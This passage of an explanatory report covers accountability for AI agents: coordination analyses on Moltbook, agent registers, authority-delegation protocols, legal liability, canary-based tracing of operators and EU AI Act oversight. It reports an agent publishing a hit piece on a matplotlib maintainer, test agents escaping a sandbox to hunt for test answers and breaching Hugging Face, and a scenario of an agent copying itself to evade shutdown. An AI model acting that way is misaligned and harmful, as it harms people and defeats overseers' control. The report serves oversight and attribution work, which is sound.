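| Similar names | 301 groups with a shared beginning and different numbers | Somebody had already taken the name without a number |
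| Replies to own posts | 1,183 agents | The agent didn't recognise its own post |

Zhang and colleagues found at least one signal in 3,734 agents (13.7%) and conclude that nearly one in seven agents belonged to a coordinated campaign. But an agent replying to itself is not evidence that it shares an operator with any other agent. If none of the 1,183 agents that replied to themselves showed another signal, excluding them would lower the share to 9.4%.

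Li found many more similar names, in 1,448 groups that together contained 6,823 of 22,020 agents (31.0%). The two studies used different data and probably different rules for what counts as similar. Li's groups average fewer than five agents, and groups that small may form because someone who finds "MoltBot" taken settles for "MoltBot_2". That explanation is much less plausible for the 141 agents in Zhang and colleagues' data that were called "coalition_node_" plus a number between 001 and 200. Whoever chose three-digit numbers presumably planned to register many agents.

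The largest case of duplicate text may not be a single operation, though Zhang and colleagues treat it as one. The same post appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, but it was an instruction for minting a crypto token called CLAW. Anyone who wanted the token presumably had to post much the same instruction, so 136 unconnected people could have produced these duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues compared the timing of agents' activity by dividing the period into ten-minute windows. For each pair, they divided the number of windows in which both agents were active by the number in which at least one was, a measure called Jaccard similarity. All 160 pairs scored above 0.5. The closest pair, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, overlapped in 61 of 64 windows, a similarity of 0.953.

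Even scores this strong could arise by chance, because 27,269 agents form about 372 million pairs. If the researchers compared them all, a coincidence that affects one pair in a million would turn up about 370 times. It would help to know whether the matching agents posted at regular intervals. Two agents that both post every four hours may have started at the same time, but a shared irregular pattern, such as posts at 03:17, 04:52 and 11:08, probably has a common cause.

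Li's strongest case is four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li writes that the evidence establishes a single human controller, but later reports that the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts and treats this as evidence against a single controller.

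The similarity scores arguably support the opposite conclusion. Average similarity was 0.157 between comments from the same account and 0.160 between comments from different accounts in the group. If four people had each used their own prompts, each person's comments would normally resemble one another more than they resembled the other people's. The two averages were nearly equal, which suggests a shared source, such as one script that fed all four accounts. Even then, four people could have been using the same script.

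Other attributions have weaker evidence. *When Agents Talk* suggests that one operator was probably behind two spam campaigns, which together produced 7,179 posts. Its evidence is their shared date, 31 January, and the account names, Hackerclaw and thehackerman. On that same day, anyone who found Moltbook's open database could post as any agent on the site.

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) record a "coordination episode" whenever a minimum number of agents act on the same post within a few minutes. They note that fan communities also behave this way, and that their labels are not confirmed cases of manipulation. They don't treat unclaimed agents as suspicious by default, because claimed agents can coordinate just as well.

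Posts with such episodes had about six times as much early engagement as similar posts without them, partly because a burst of comments counts as early engagement by definition. They also got about 3.4 times as much exposure in the site's feeds, which doesn't follow from the definition, though popular posts attract bursts of comments anyway. On Moltbook, the median post that got a comment got its first within 16 seconds, according to Zhang and colleagues.

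The behaviour of independent parties can also become coordinated without any contact. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers, although the programs had no direct way to communicate.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how the evidence will be used. A platform could count the votes of all 141 coalition_node_ agents as one vote and do little harm if it was wrong. Holding one person liable for everything those agents did would require better evidence, such as a shared payment card or login.

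Reid and colleagues would rather prevent the problem than rely on statistical detection, which would be a backup. They would require proof of personhood and tie each agent to its owner's credential, so that other agents could see when several counterparties have the same owner. The credentials should work against someone who registers a hundred agents, but not against someone who takes over a hundred agents belonging to other people. Reid and colleagues describe research in which a minority of compromised agents pulled a group debate towards the attacker's chosen answer. In a real attack like this, each compromised agent could have a different, genuine and innocent owner.

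### One agent with many people behind it

Suppose the lamp wholesaler now gets an agent of its own to buy stock from manufacturers. Control might be divided like this:

| Person or company | What they can change | Whether they can stop the agent | Where their name appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, a developer in the IT department | Instructions and tools, until the launch | Not after the launch | The history of changes to the code |
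| Administrator | Permissions and keys | Yes, immediately | The IT department's records |
| Business owner, the head of purchasing | Goals and spending limits, by asking IT | Only through the administrator | The company's register of agents |
| Users, six buyers | The tasks they give it | Only their own tasks | The task log, if it records users |
| Supplier, a software firm | The product and the underlying model | Yes, by closing the account | The contract |

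A manufacturer that receives a strange order from a wholesaler's agent on a Saturday sees only the wholesaler's company name. It needs to reach the administrator, whose name appears nowhere outside the IT department. If it got access to the register, it would find the name of the head of purchasing, who can explain what the agent is for but has to call the administrator to stop it.

The wholesaler may not be able to work out what happened either. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which a company can identify the agent at fault but not the person accountable for it. The agent may use an account that several people share. It may serve several people without recording who asked for what, which is a risk with the six buyers. Or the company may never have connected the agent's identity to a person. Reid and colleagues regard these as gaps in routine administration, because mature standards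 already exist for closing them.

The cause of an error can be harder to establish than who owns the agents. If one agent misreads the stock level, another rounds up the quantity and a third picks the fastest delivery, the combined order may be absurd even though each step seems reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and accept that better records won't identify a decisive step, because there isn't one. They suggest that companies decide in advance which roles are accountable, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding such a step.

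### Registers, sponsors and orphaned agents

A company can keep a register of its agents. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, so that copies can be told apart in the logs. They also recommend linking each copy to a named owner, who oversees its configuration and behaviour, and managing agents in the system that already handles staff accounts.

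In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller entry as part of a design by their company, ChainIT. The entry lists the organisation, a responsible party or role, the software, the tools the agent may use, its risk class, its public key and its earlier versions. They stress that the entry establishes what the agent is, not what it may do.

It is probably best to enter both a person and a role in the register. A role such as "head of purchasing" stays correct when somebody new takes the job, but there is no one to call while the post is vacant. A person's name gives outsiders and colleagues someone to call, but only until that person leaves, so the personnel department should probably check the register whenever someone resigns.

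The named employee, sometimes called the agent's sponsor, should also have a successor. One workable rule would be to pass the agent to the sponsor's manager, who would have two weeks to adopt it or shut it down. Besides changing the name, someone has to replace any keys the sponsor knew and move the agent off the sponsor's personal accounts. Otherwise the agent may stop without warning when IT closes those accounts, or, as in the lamp shop, keep ordering because nobody closed them.

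Some agents shouldn't stop abruptly. An agent that suggests lamps to customers can safely be off for a week, but one that monitors the temperature in a warehouse may need a person to take over before anyone switches it off. The register should therefore also record what to do if the sponsor disappears.

An agent can lose its supervising agent as well as its human owner. If the administrator shuts down the wholesaler's purchasing agent after it has started three helpers, the helpers may keep running unseen. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should automatically shut down everything it started, and that each helper should have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails. They would also cap the number of helpers and the resources they can use. In their most extreme scenario, an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. Its actions would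 still be attributable to the company that first deployed it, but nobody there would be overseeing them.

A time limit also helps when humans are absent, provided a person has to renew the agent. If a program renews it every month, the agent can keep running after everyone who knew its purpose is gone.

No register can list an agent that nobody reported. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organisations have unapproved agents in use, often without their directors' knowledge. This is their understanding, not a survey result, so it's hard to know how common the problem is. A company could look for missing agents by comparing its register with the keys it has issued and its bills from AI suppliers. This would still miss an agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop and pays for with a personal card.

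### Checking another company's agent

The manufacturer can't see the internal register, so even a perfect one doesn't help it. It wants to know whether the person behind the agent had the power to commit the wholesaler, and whether that power covers this order. Blackburn and colleagues designed their protocol for this problem, and it covers human employees as well as agents.

The protocol starts with a record in which the company states who may act for it, for what purpose, up to what amount and with whose approval. For example, the governing body of a company called Acme gives Jane, the finance director, authority to approve vendor payments of up to $100,000. Payments above $25,000 also need a second person's approval. The record also lets Jane delegate a smaller power to a purchasing agent, which may pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent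 may not pass this power on.

Suppose the agent wants to pay an approved vendor's invoice for $3,800:

1. The agent sets out the payment in a fixed format, including the payee, the account and the amount. Software computes a fingerprint of it.
2. The protocol's software checks that this is the registered agent, that Jane's grant and the company record behind it are still valid, and that the payment is within the limits.
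3. It sets aside $3,800 of the monthly allowance so that no other request can use it.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within minutes.
5. The payment system computes the fingerprint again from the instruction it is about to send. If the two match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

Setting the money aside would have stopped the hotel owner's agent from spending the same allowance at several wholesalers. If $5,000 of the allowance is left and two $4,000 requests arrive together, one succeeds and the other fails. The fingerprint guards against a common fraud in which someone changes the vendor's bank account after a person has approved the payment. The altered payment has a different fingerprint, so the approval no longer counts.

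For a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, the agent can only prepare a proposal. Jane and the second approver must then approve that exact payment. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's limits, so the same $5,000 ceiling applies to its next proposal.

The software may rely on a recent copy of the information about whether a grant is still valid, but only within a limit:

current time − time of the copy ≤ the shorter of the limits set by the risk level and by the company's policy

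If the risk level allows a copy to be 30 minutes old but the policy allows only 10, a 12-minute-old copy is too old. For a new payee or an irreversible payment, the software has to check the current status. The record of the original grant is permanent, so an investigator can later see what the agent was allowed to do on a given day, even if Jane has since left.

The design is careful, but it comes from a company that wants to sell it, and the paper reports no tests. Existing payment systems generally don't accept these credentials, so banks would need connecting software. The worked examples also concern payments, but a manufacturer that ships goods 30 days before it is paid would have to ask for the evidence when it takes the order.

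Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't stop two approvers from colluding, or a properly authorised person from believing a false invoice. The manufacturer also has to trust ChainIT's check that the people who signed Acme's authority record were its governing body.

Reid and colleagues list controls for companies whose agents deal with each other under shared rules, though they don't make policy recommendations. Each agent should have an identity that leads to a company the others can verify. Each company should sign the record of what its agents did, and the records should go into a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. A signed record may still be false, but signing commits the company to it. If a buyer's and a seller's records conflict, neither can later produce a more convenient version.

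They also give an example of why checking an agent's authority once is not enough. A company mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues would have the agent seek confirmation before committing, and would add a cooling-off period in which either company can intervene. That seems sensible for servers, but it would be inconvenient for urgent purchases, such as food a restaurant needs the same day.

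The open internet may have no shared rules or log. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but an agent on a hobbyist's computer has no equivalent issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this with the early web, where most sites had no security certificate until Let's Encrypt, a free service, made them easy to get. They think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise something similar for agents, but none has taken this on.

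### How the law treats companies and nominees

A company can act only through others, so courts have long had to decide whose acts count as the company's own. The answer depends partly on the law in question. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a store manager's failure to prevent a misleading price was not Tesco's own failure. In *Meridian* (1995), the Privy Council treated an investment manager's knowledge as the company's, although his superiors knew nothing of the deal. The law in that case required investors to disclose large shareholdings, and a company could otherwise have avoided this duty by keeping its directors ignorant.

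A company might similarly argue that it isn't responsible for its agent's mistakes. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this, as Blycha and colleagues recount. That case concerned what a chatbot told a customer, so it doesn't settle what happens when an agent exceeds a spending limit. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a US court let a claim proceed that a supplier of AI hiring software had acted as the employers' agent. The court didn't find the supplier liable, but the case shows that a victim may be able to pursue more than one company.

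Company law also deals with people who put someone else's name on the paperwork. A nominee shareholder holds shares for another person, much as the friend who claims an agent on Moltbook holds the account for its operator. UK companies generally have to report the people with significant control over them. This usually means anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, but it can include someone who controls the company in another way. The law treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person the nominee holds them for.

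Percentage thresholds such as 25% don't carry over to agents, because a set of instructions can't be divided into shares. The UK rule on "shadow directors" fits better. The law can treat someone as a shadow director if the official directors usually follow their instructions, even if no document names that person. For an agent, the equivalent would be the person whose instructions the owner of record usually follows.

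A platform could ask every claimant whether somebody else writes the agent's instructions or pays the claimant to hold the account. Some claimants would lie, as some companies do about their owners. But a friend who now posts a claim code as a favour would have to make a false statement to hide the operator, and the platform could penalise that statement without proving who wrote each post.

### One named person or the whole organisation

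The reasons for naming one person as responsible for an agent are mainly practical. When an agent misbehaves, somebody has to respond to the report, know what the agent is for and get it stopped. If a whole department is responsible, each member can assume that someone else is dealing with it. A named person also has a reason to ask whether the agent is still needed, because they would be the one embarrassed if it caused trouble.

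But the named person may have had little say. The head of purchasing didn't choose the model, write the instructions or decide that IT would have nobody on call at weekends. Making them pay for the damage would be unfair and would rarely compensate the victim, since few employees could cover a large loss. It would also encourage companies to name someone junior.

The organisation usually has more money and insurance than its staff, it outlasts them, and it decides how much to spend on safeguards. If it is liable, the manufacturer doesn't need to find out which employee made the mistake. This matters most when the harm came from several reasonable steps and no employee made a mistake.

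Company liability can still put little pressure on the people inside the company, especially if the damages are smaller than the savings from running agents carelessly. Directors' duties add some pressure. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors must take reasonable steps to learn what happens in their company, so harm from an unapproved agent can count as something they ought to have known about. It is an open question whether companies should also be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took every reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless the risk could be managed and insured in practice.

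They propose a public register that would tie each agent to one or more identified legal persons. Legal persons include companies, so an entry might not name a human. The register would give the manufacturer someone to sue, but not necessarily a person to contact at the weekend.

A register could reasonably combine the two approaches by requiring both a company that pays and a person who can get the agent stopped. The EU AI Act similarly places duties on the deployer, including a duty to assign human overseers to high-risk systems. The person named in the register would answer to their employer for doing the job properly, and to outsiders only for their own wrongdoing.

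This arrangement fails if somebody sets up a company with no money so that its AI agents can run up debts. Holding that company liable gets the victim nothing, and its named employee may be paid to act as a front. The victim then needs to find whoever instructs that employee.

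## Finding the operator of an agent nobody has claimed

Some agents do harm without any name that the victim can see, not even that of an empty company on a register. The only way to find the operator is then to work back from what the agent did, which is called attribution. Two incidents in 2026 show what can happen without an established procedure for this. In one, the operator eventually came forward anonymously. In the other, the company behind the agents found out almost by accident.

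### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Willison (2026) reports that in February an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

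The agent's post was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. He could tell that the agent ran on OpenClaw, but not who operated it.

Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To test any claim, he asked the claimant to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Unlike claiming an agent on Moltbook, this requires access to the agent's own accounts.

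Six days after the attack, somebody published an explanation on the agent's blog. This showed that the writer had access to the blog, but Shambaugh still describes the operator as unverifiable. The operator wrote that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they had switched between models from several providers. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

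Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, partly because the account had been active day and night for 59 hours. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and better evidence is unlikely to appear. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, but the account shows only what the agent did on GitHub.

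The agent did stop, so the anonymous confession was worth something. But Shambaugh still had nobody to hold responsible.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company could reconstruct the attack in detail from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it didn't know which model the agent used, or whether the model was commercial or one that anybody can download. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

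Tracing the attack's connections back would have led to a bystander. The agents had operated from an unsecured program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company (Fortune, 2026). They also used a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site to exchange commands and results with the machines they had taken over, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and they had escaped from the isolated test environment to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI's report gives the following sequence:

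| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to a test run, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack |
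| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights an exchange on 20 July in which OpenAI discovered that it was behind the attack while trying to get some exposed credentials cancelled. Its investigation had started with an alert triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If those agents had been harder to detect, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

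Hugging Face told OpenAI on 20 July that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. That clue would have been hard to interpret by itself, since an outside attacker who had also broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace.

Identifying OpenAI as the operator showed that the attack had resulted from a test that went wrong. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

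### Planting a signal in the vendor's logs

The two companies made the connection because both sets of records contained the same distinctive strings, the stolen credentials. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that would create such a match on purpose. The paper first appeared in May, and a later revision discusses the Hugging Face case.

The protocol addresses the gap between what a victim can see and what the model's vendor can see. A victim sees an agent's messages or network traffic, but not the model calls behind them. The vendor, the company that hosts the model, sees each call and the account that made it, but not what the agent does elsewhere. Investigators can already connect the two with platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that these methods work for individual cases, but think they are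 too slow for the number of incidents that agents will cause.

Suppose an agent keeps sending the lamp wholesaler abusive demands for refunds on lamps that nobody bought. The wholesaler reports this to an authority, which could be the police, a platform's abuse team or another organisation that vendors recognise. The search then has four steps:

1. The authority writes a reply for the wholesaler to send, with an invented return number, RMA-7T4Q19. The agent's software passes the reply to the model so that the model can answer it.
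2. The authority notes that the agent received the reply at 14:10. It gives the number to each participating vendor and asks for a search of the period from 14:05 to 14:15, which allows for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. Each vendor searches what its models received in those ten minutes. One of them finds the number in a session.
4. That vendor looks up the account. It can warn the customer, restrict or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authority for investigation or legal proceedings.

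Neither the operator nor the agent has to cooperate, but the agent must read the signal. This is easy to arrange if the agent answers messages. If it moves from one target to the next, the authority has to predict where it will go and leave a marked page or file there, with a trigger that records when something opens it.

Sometimes the authority doesn't need to plant anything, because under Chocron and colleagues' definition any long enough text that the agent has read qualifies if it is unique in the period searched. The credentials stolen from Hugging Face would probably have qualified, provided OpenAI searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' sessions.

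Chocron and colleagues also argue that the signal must originate with the authority. Their proposal assumes logs that include the model's output, so this requirement seems too strong for agents that publish text. The matplotlib agent's post was public, so a vendor could have searched its models' logged output for a sentence from the post. This search would fail if the operator had edited the text, and it would be less useful against an intruder that publishes nothing.

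### Exact-text and meaning-based signals

The return number is an exact-text signal, which Chocron and colleagues call a lexical canary. It is easy to search for, and a random code is very unlikely to occur twice by chance. In their tests, the search found every code they put into a conversation or into a practice website's responses, as long as nothing filtered the text before it reached the model.

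Ordinary processing can lose a code, though. Speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, and an agent may summarise a long page and leave out the code before the text reaches the model. Codes in visible text and file names survived better than codes in the hidden parts of a web page.

A meaning-based signal, or semantic canary, survives rewording. It could be a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the way a page is organised. Each of these is common, so the authority uses a secret combination of them. In the conversation tests, for example, it drew five writing habits from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 different sets. A language model then rewrote five of the user's messages so that each showed one of the habits. The vendor's software estimates which of the five habits are present in each session and reports any session with at least three.

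Requiring several habits makes the search much more selective. Suppose each habit occurs in 12% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. The probability that a conversation has at least three of the five is then

10 × 0.12³ × 0.88² + 5 × 0.12⁴ × 0.88 + 0.12⁵ ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4%. The 12% is an invented figure, and real habits often occur together, so the false-match rate has to come from measurement.

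Exact codes offer little protection against operators who try to avoid detection. Meaning-based signals are harder to evade without making the agent worse at its task, but operators can still evade them, and the signals' resistance varied considerably between the settings that Chocron and colleagues tested.

### False matches

Chocron and colleagues tested meaning-based signals in three settings. The conversations were artificial, with twelve messages each, and came from a small language model. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the cyber sessions, an agent tried to break into fifteen practice websites. The first three rows below use the thresholds that the paper selects as examples, and the last two use stricter ones:

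| Setting | Signals required | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched | False candidates among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.2% | 20 |

Suppose 10,000 conversations are running on a vendor's models during the search period, and one of them belongs to the agent that is harassing the wholesaler. At the first conversation threshold, the search will probably return the right conversation, along with about 150 others. A candidate picked at random from that list has about a 0.6% chance of being the right one. With a million conversations, the search would return about 15,000 false candidates.

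The vendor therefore gets a list of customers to investigate, and Chocron and colleagues present it that way too. Suspending everyone on the list would punish about 150 innocent customers to stop one agent.

If the agent is still answering, the authority can shorten the list by sending a second message with a new set of signals. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only about two of the 150 false candidates would match again, while the right account would match both times in about 93% of cases. In practice, a customer whose writing style matched once is probably more likely than average to match again, so more than two might remain. A reviewer could also compare what each session's model wrote with the messages that the wholesaler received, which would often identify the right account.

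None of the tests used a vendor's production logs, so the measured rates may not hold for them. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the software more text to find signals in, so the recovery rates may be too high. The cyber false-match rate comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from roughly 2% to 8%.

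An exact code can also lead to the wrong person. If one of the wholesaler's employees pastes the exchange into a chatbot to ask for advice, the return number appears in the employee's session too. Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his own case, so a code planted in the GitHub discussion could have pointed to him. A short search period reduces this risk.

### From a vendor account to a person

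A confirmed match shows that a session under a particular account received the planted text at about the right time. This is fairly good evidence, like a billing record that comes straight from the company. Hugging Face's case is an exception because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so anyone requesting a search of its logs would have been asking it to find evidence against itself. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest.

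The account holder may not be the operator. For the lamp shop's agent, the AI company's log would lead to the software firm, which would have to check its own records to find the shop. The shop would have to work out which employee was involved. Someone may also have stolen the key to the account, or opened the account with a throwaway email address if the vendor doesn't check identities.

Even the right account may belong to somebody who did nothing wrong. If text on a web page hijacks an agent, the search leads to the agent's operator, not to whoever wrote the text. The vendor can still get the agent stopped, but deciding who is liable requires a separate investigation.

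The matplotlib operator used several providers, so the search would have taken more work. The agent checked GitHub for mentions of its name, so a marked comment would probably have reached one of the models. But the authority would have had to ask every provider, and the one that found the comment would have had only part of the agent's history.

### Agents and vendors outside the protocol's reach

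An operator who runs a model on their own computer has no vendor, so there is no outside log to search. When commercial models refused to process the attack data, Hugging Face's staff analysed it with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on the company's own machines. An attacker with enough hardware could also run a model this way.

Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents and argue that even malicious operators tend to use hosted models, which are easier to set up and more capable. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. The argument is plausible for difficult attacks but weaker for harassment, because writing an abusive blog post doesn't require the best available model.

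The search also fails if the vendor has deleted the relevant logs. Meaning-based searches may need more than the stored text, because one version relies on a temporary copy of the model's internal activity. If a victim takes a week to find the right authority, the data may already be gone.

Vendors must also agree to take part. If a vendor reports no match, the authority can't easily tell whether the agent used another company's model or the vendor barely looked. Standards could specify what records vendors keep, but Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that standards can't determine who has to comply, who inspects vendors or what the penalties are. Governments would have to set those rules, and an operator could still choose a vendor in a country without them.

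### Privacy objections and safeguards

Most of the customers whose sessions a vendor searches have nothing to do with the incident. An exact-text search reveals little about them, but a meaning-based search requires software to assess the mood or style of every conversation in the period. Some innocent customers will end up on a list for human review. The protocol also gives vendors a reason to keep logs they might otherwise delete.

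Abuse by the authority is a more serious risk. A government could put marked text on a website critical of it and ask vendors which accounts' agents had read the page. Technically, this would be the same search that finds the agent harassing the wholesaler. Only the reason for the request differs, so the protection depends on somebody checking that reason.

Chocron and colleagues propose, as safeguards, that vendors accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate basis, limit how many each party can make, and record them for audit. The search would take place inside the vendor's systems, so the authority wouldn't see unrelated conversations. A match would go through the vendor's abuse or legal process for review before anyone acted on it, and the threshold would depend on how much harm a false match could do. Operators wouldn't have to register in advance or reveal their identity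 all the time, which makes the protocol less intrusive than a real-name scheme for every agent.

These safeguards give a lot of discretion to whoever approves the authorities. A platform's abuse team could qualify, although it doesn't answer to the public as a court does. The vendor also keeps each request secret from the operator. That makes sense during an investigation, but the protocol doesn't require anyone to tell people afterwards that a search identified them. The Chinese identity system has the same weakness.

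Many cases could end without anyone outside the vendor learning the operator's name. If the messages to the wholesaler come from a badly configured agent, the vendor can stop them by warning its customer or suspending the account. The wholesaler needs the name only to claim compensation or bring a complaint, and a court could then decide whether the vendor has to disclose it. Publishing a name is risky even when the victim has good reason to be angry. Shambaugh found clues to who operated the agent in his case but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

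## Why human oversight rules need a known operator

Tracing an agent to its operator usually starts after the agent has done harm. Human oversight rules are meant to put a person in charge earlier, while the system is running. The best-known is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest and covers only high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it keeps a regulated product, such as a medical device, safe, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed purposes are in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing.

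The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover them, so an agent with a purpose on the Act's high-risk list must follow the high-risk rules like any other system with that purpose. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

### Article 14 in plain words

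The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Monitoring software can help, but neither the software nor "the IT department" can be the overseer. Testing an agent before launch is not enough, because oversight must be possible during use.

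Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Ordinary business losses are not included, so the lamp shop's €4,000 order would not count even if its agent were high-risk. The paragraph covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition of such misuse mentions interaction with other AI systems, which matters for agents that deal with other agents.

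Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider builds some of them into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. A software firm might build in a pause button and instruct its customers to check a sample of decisions every day. The provider must work out both kinds of measures before anyone starts using the system.

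Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. Suppose the lamp shop uses an agent to screen applicants for a sales job:

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | Notice that the agent rejects everyone with a foreign degree |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Read some low-ranked applications instead of trusting the ranking |
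| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 predicts success in the job or only measures overlap with the advert |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite an applicant whom the agent rejected |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Pause it before it sends rejections, without losing any applications |

The provider must supply the system in a way that makes all this possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". Training can teach an overseer what a score means, but overriding or stopping the agent also requires access, which only somebody who controls the agent can grant.

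Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the law allowed a stadium to scan its visitors for banned fans, one guard's confirmation would not be enough to turn somebody away. The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

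This is the only case in which Article 14 itself requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a human in the loop is one possible measure. An overseer may instead let the system run and step in when something looks wrong, if that is enough for the risk.

### Who appoints the overseer and what the logs contain

Article 14 is mainly about the product. Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which since July 2026 has only required companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level.

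The deployer can otherwise organise the work as it likes. According to the European Commission, companies don't have to designate an AI officer. One employee could presumably oversee several systems if they have enough time and access for each.

Article 26 also gives the deployer duties that require access to the system. The deployer must monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the distributor and the authorities. An unpaid friend who posted a claim code on X could not carry out these duties for an agent running on someone else's computer.

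People affected by the system learn less. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them about its use. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using one in the workplace. Neither duty requires naming the overseer.

The overseer's name may not be in the logs either. Article 12 (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The records should help people spot risks, track the system's performance after release, and monitor its operation. For most systems, the article doesn't require the records to identify the human overseer.

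Remote biometric identification is the exception, because its logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. If two guards share a login, the log can't show that two people checked the match, so the system needs a way to tell them apart. This is the closest these articles come to identity binding, but it identifies the people who verified a result, not the system's operator.

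The logging rule may have a gap. It refers to the verification that Article 14 requires, so where national law exempts the police from the two-person check, there may be no such verification and no names to record. People may have most reason to want a record in those cases, since a false match can lead to an arrest.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Many agents run on a supplier's servers, so the lamp shop would need to know what its supplier keeps. An applicant who complains after seven months could find the record gone.

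### The argument for a known deployer

None of these articles mentions claiming an agent or proving who runs it. They still depend on someone being able to establish this, for the following reasons:

1. A deployer must assign human overseers to a high-risk system.
2. An authority can enforce that duty only against a deployer it can identify.
3. The overseers must be able to override and stop the system.
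4. A deployer can give them only the powers that it has, or that a supplier provides.
5. Enforceable oversight therefore needs a known deployer with real control over the system.

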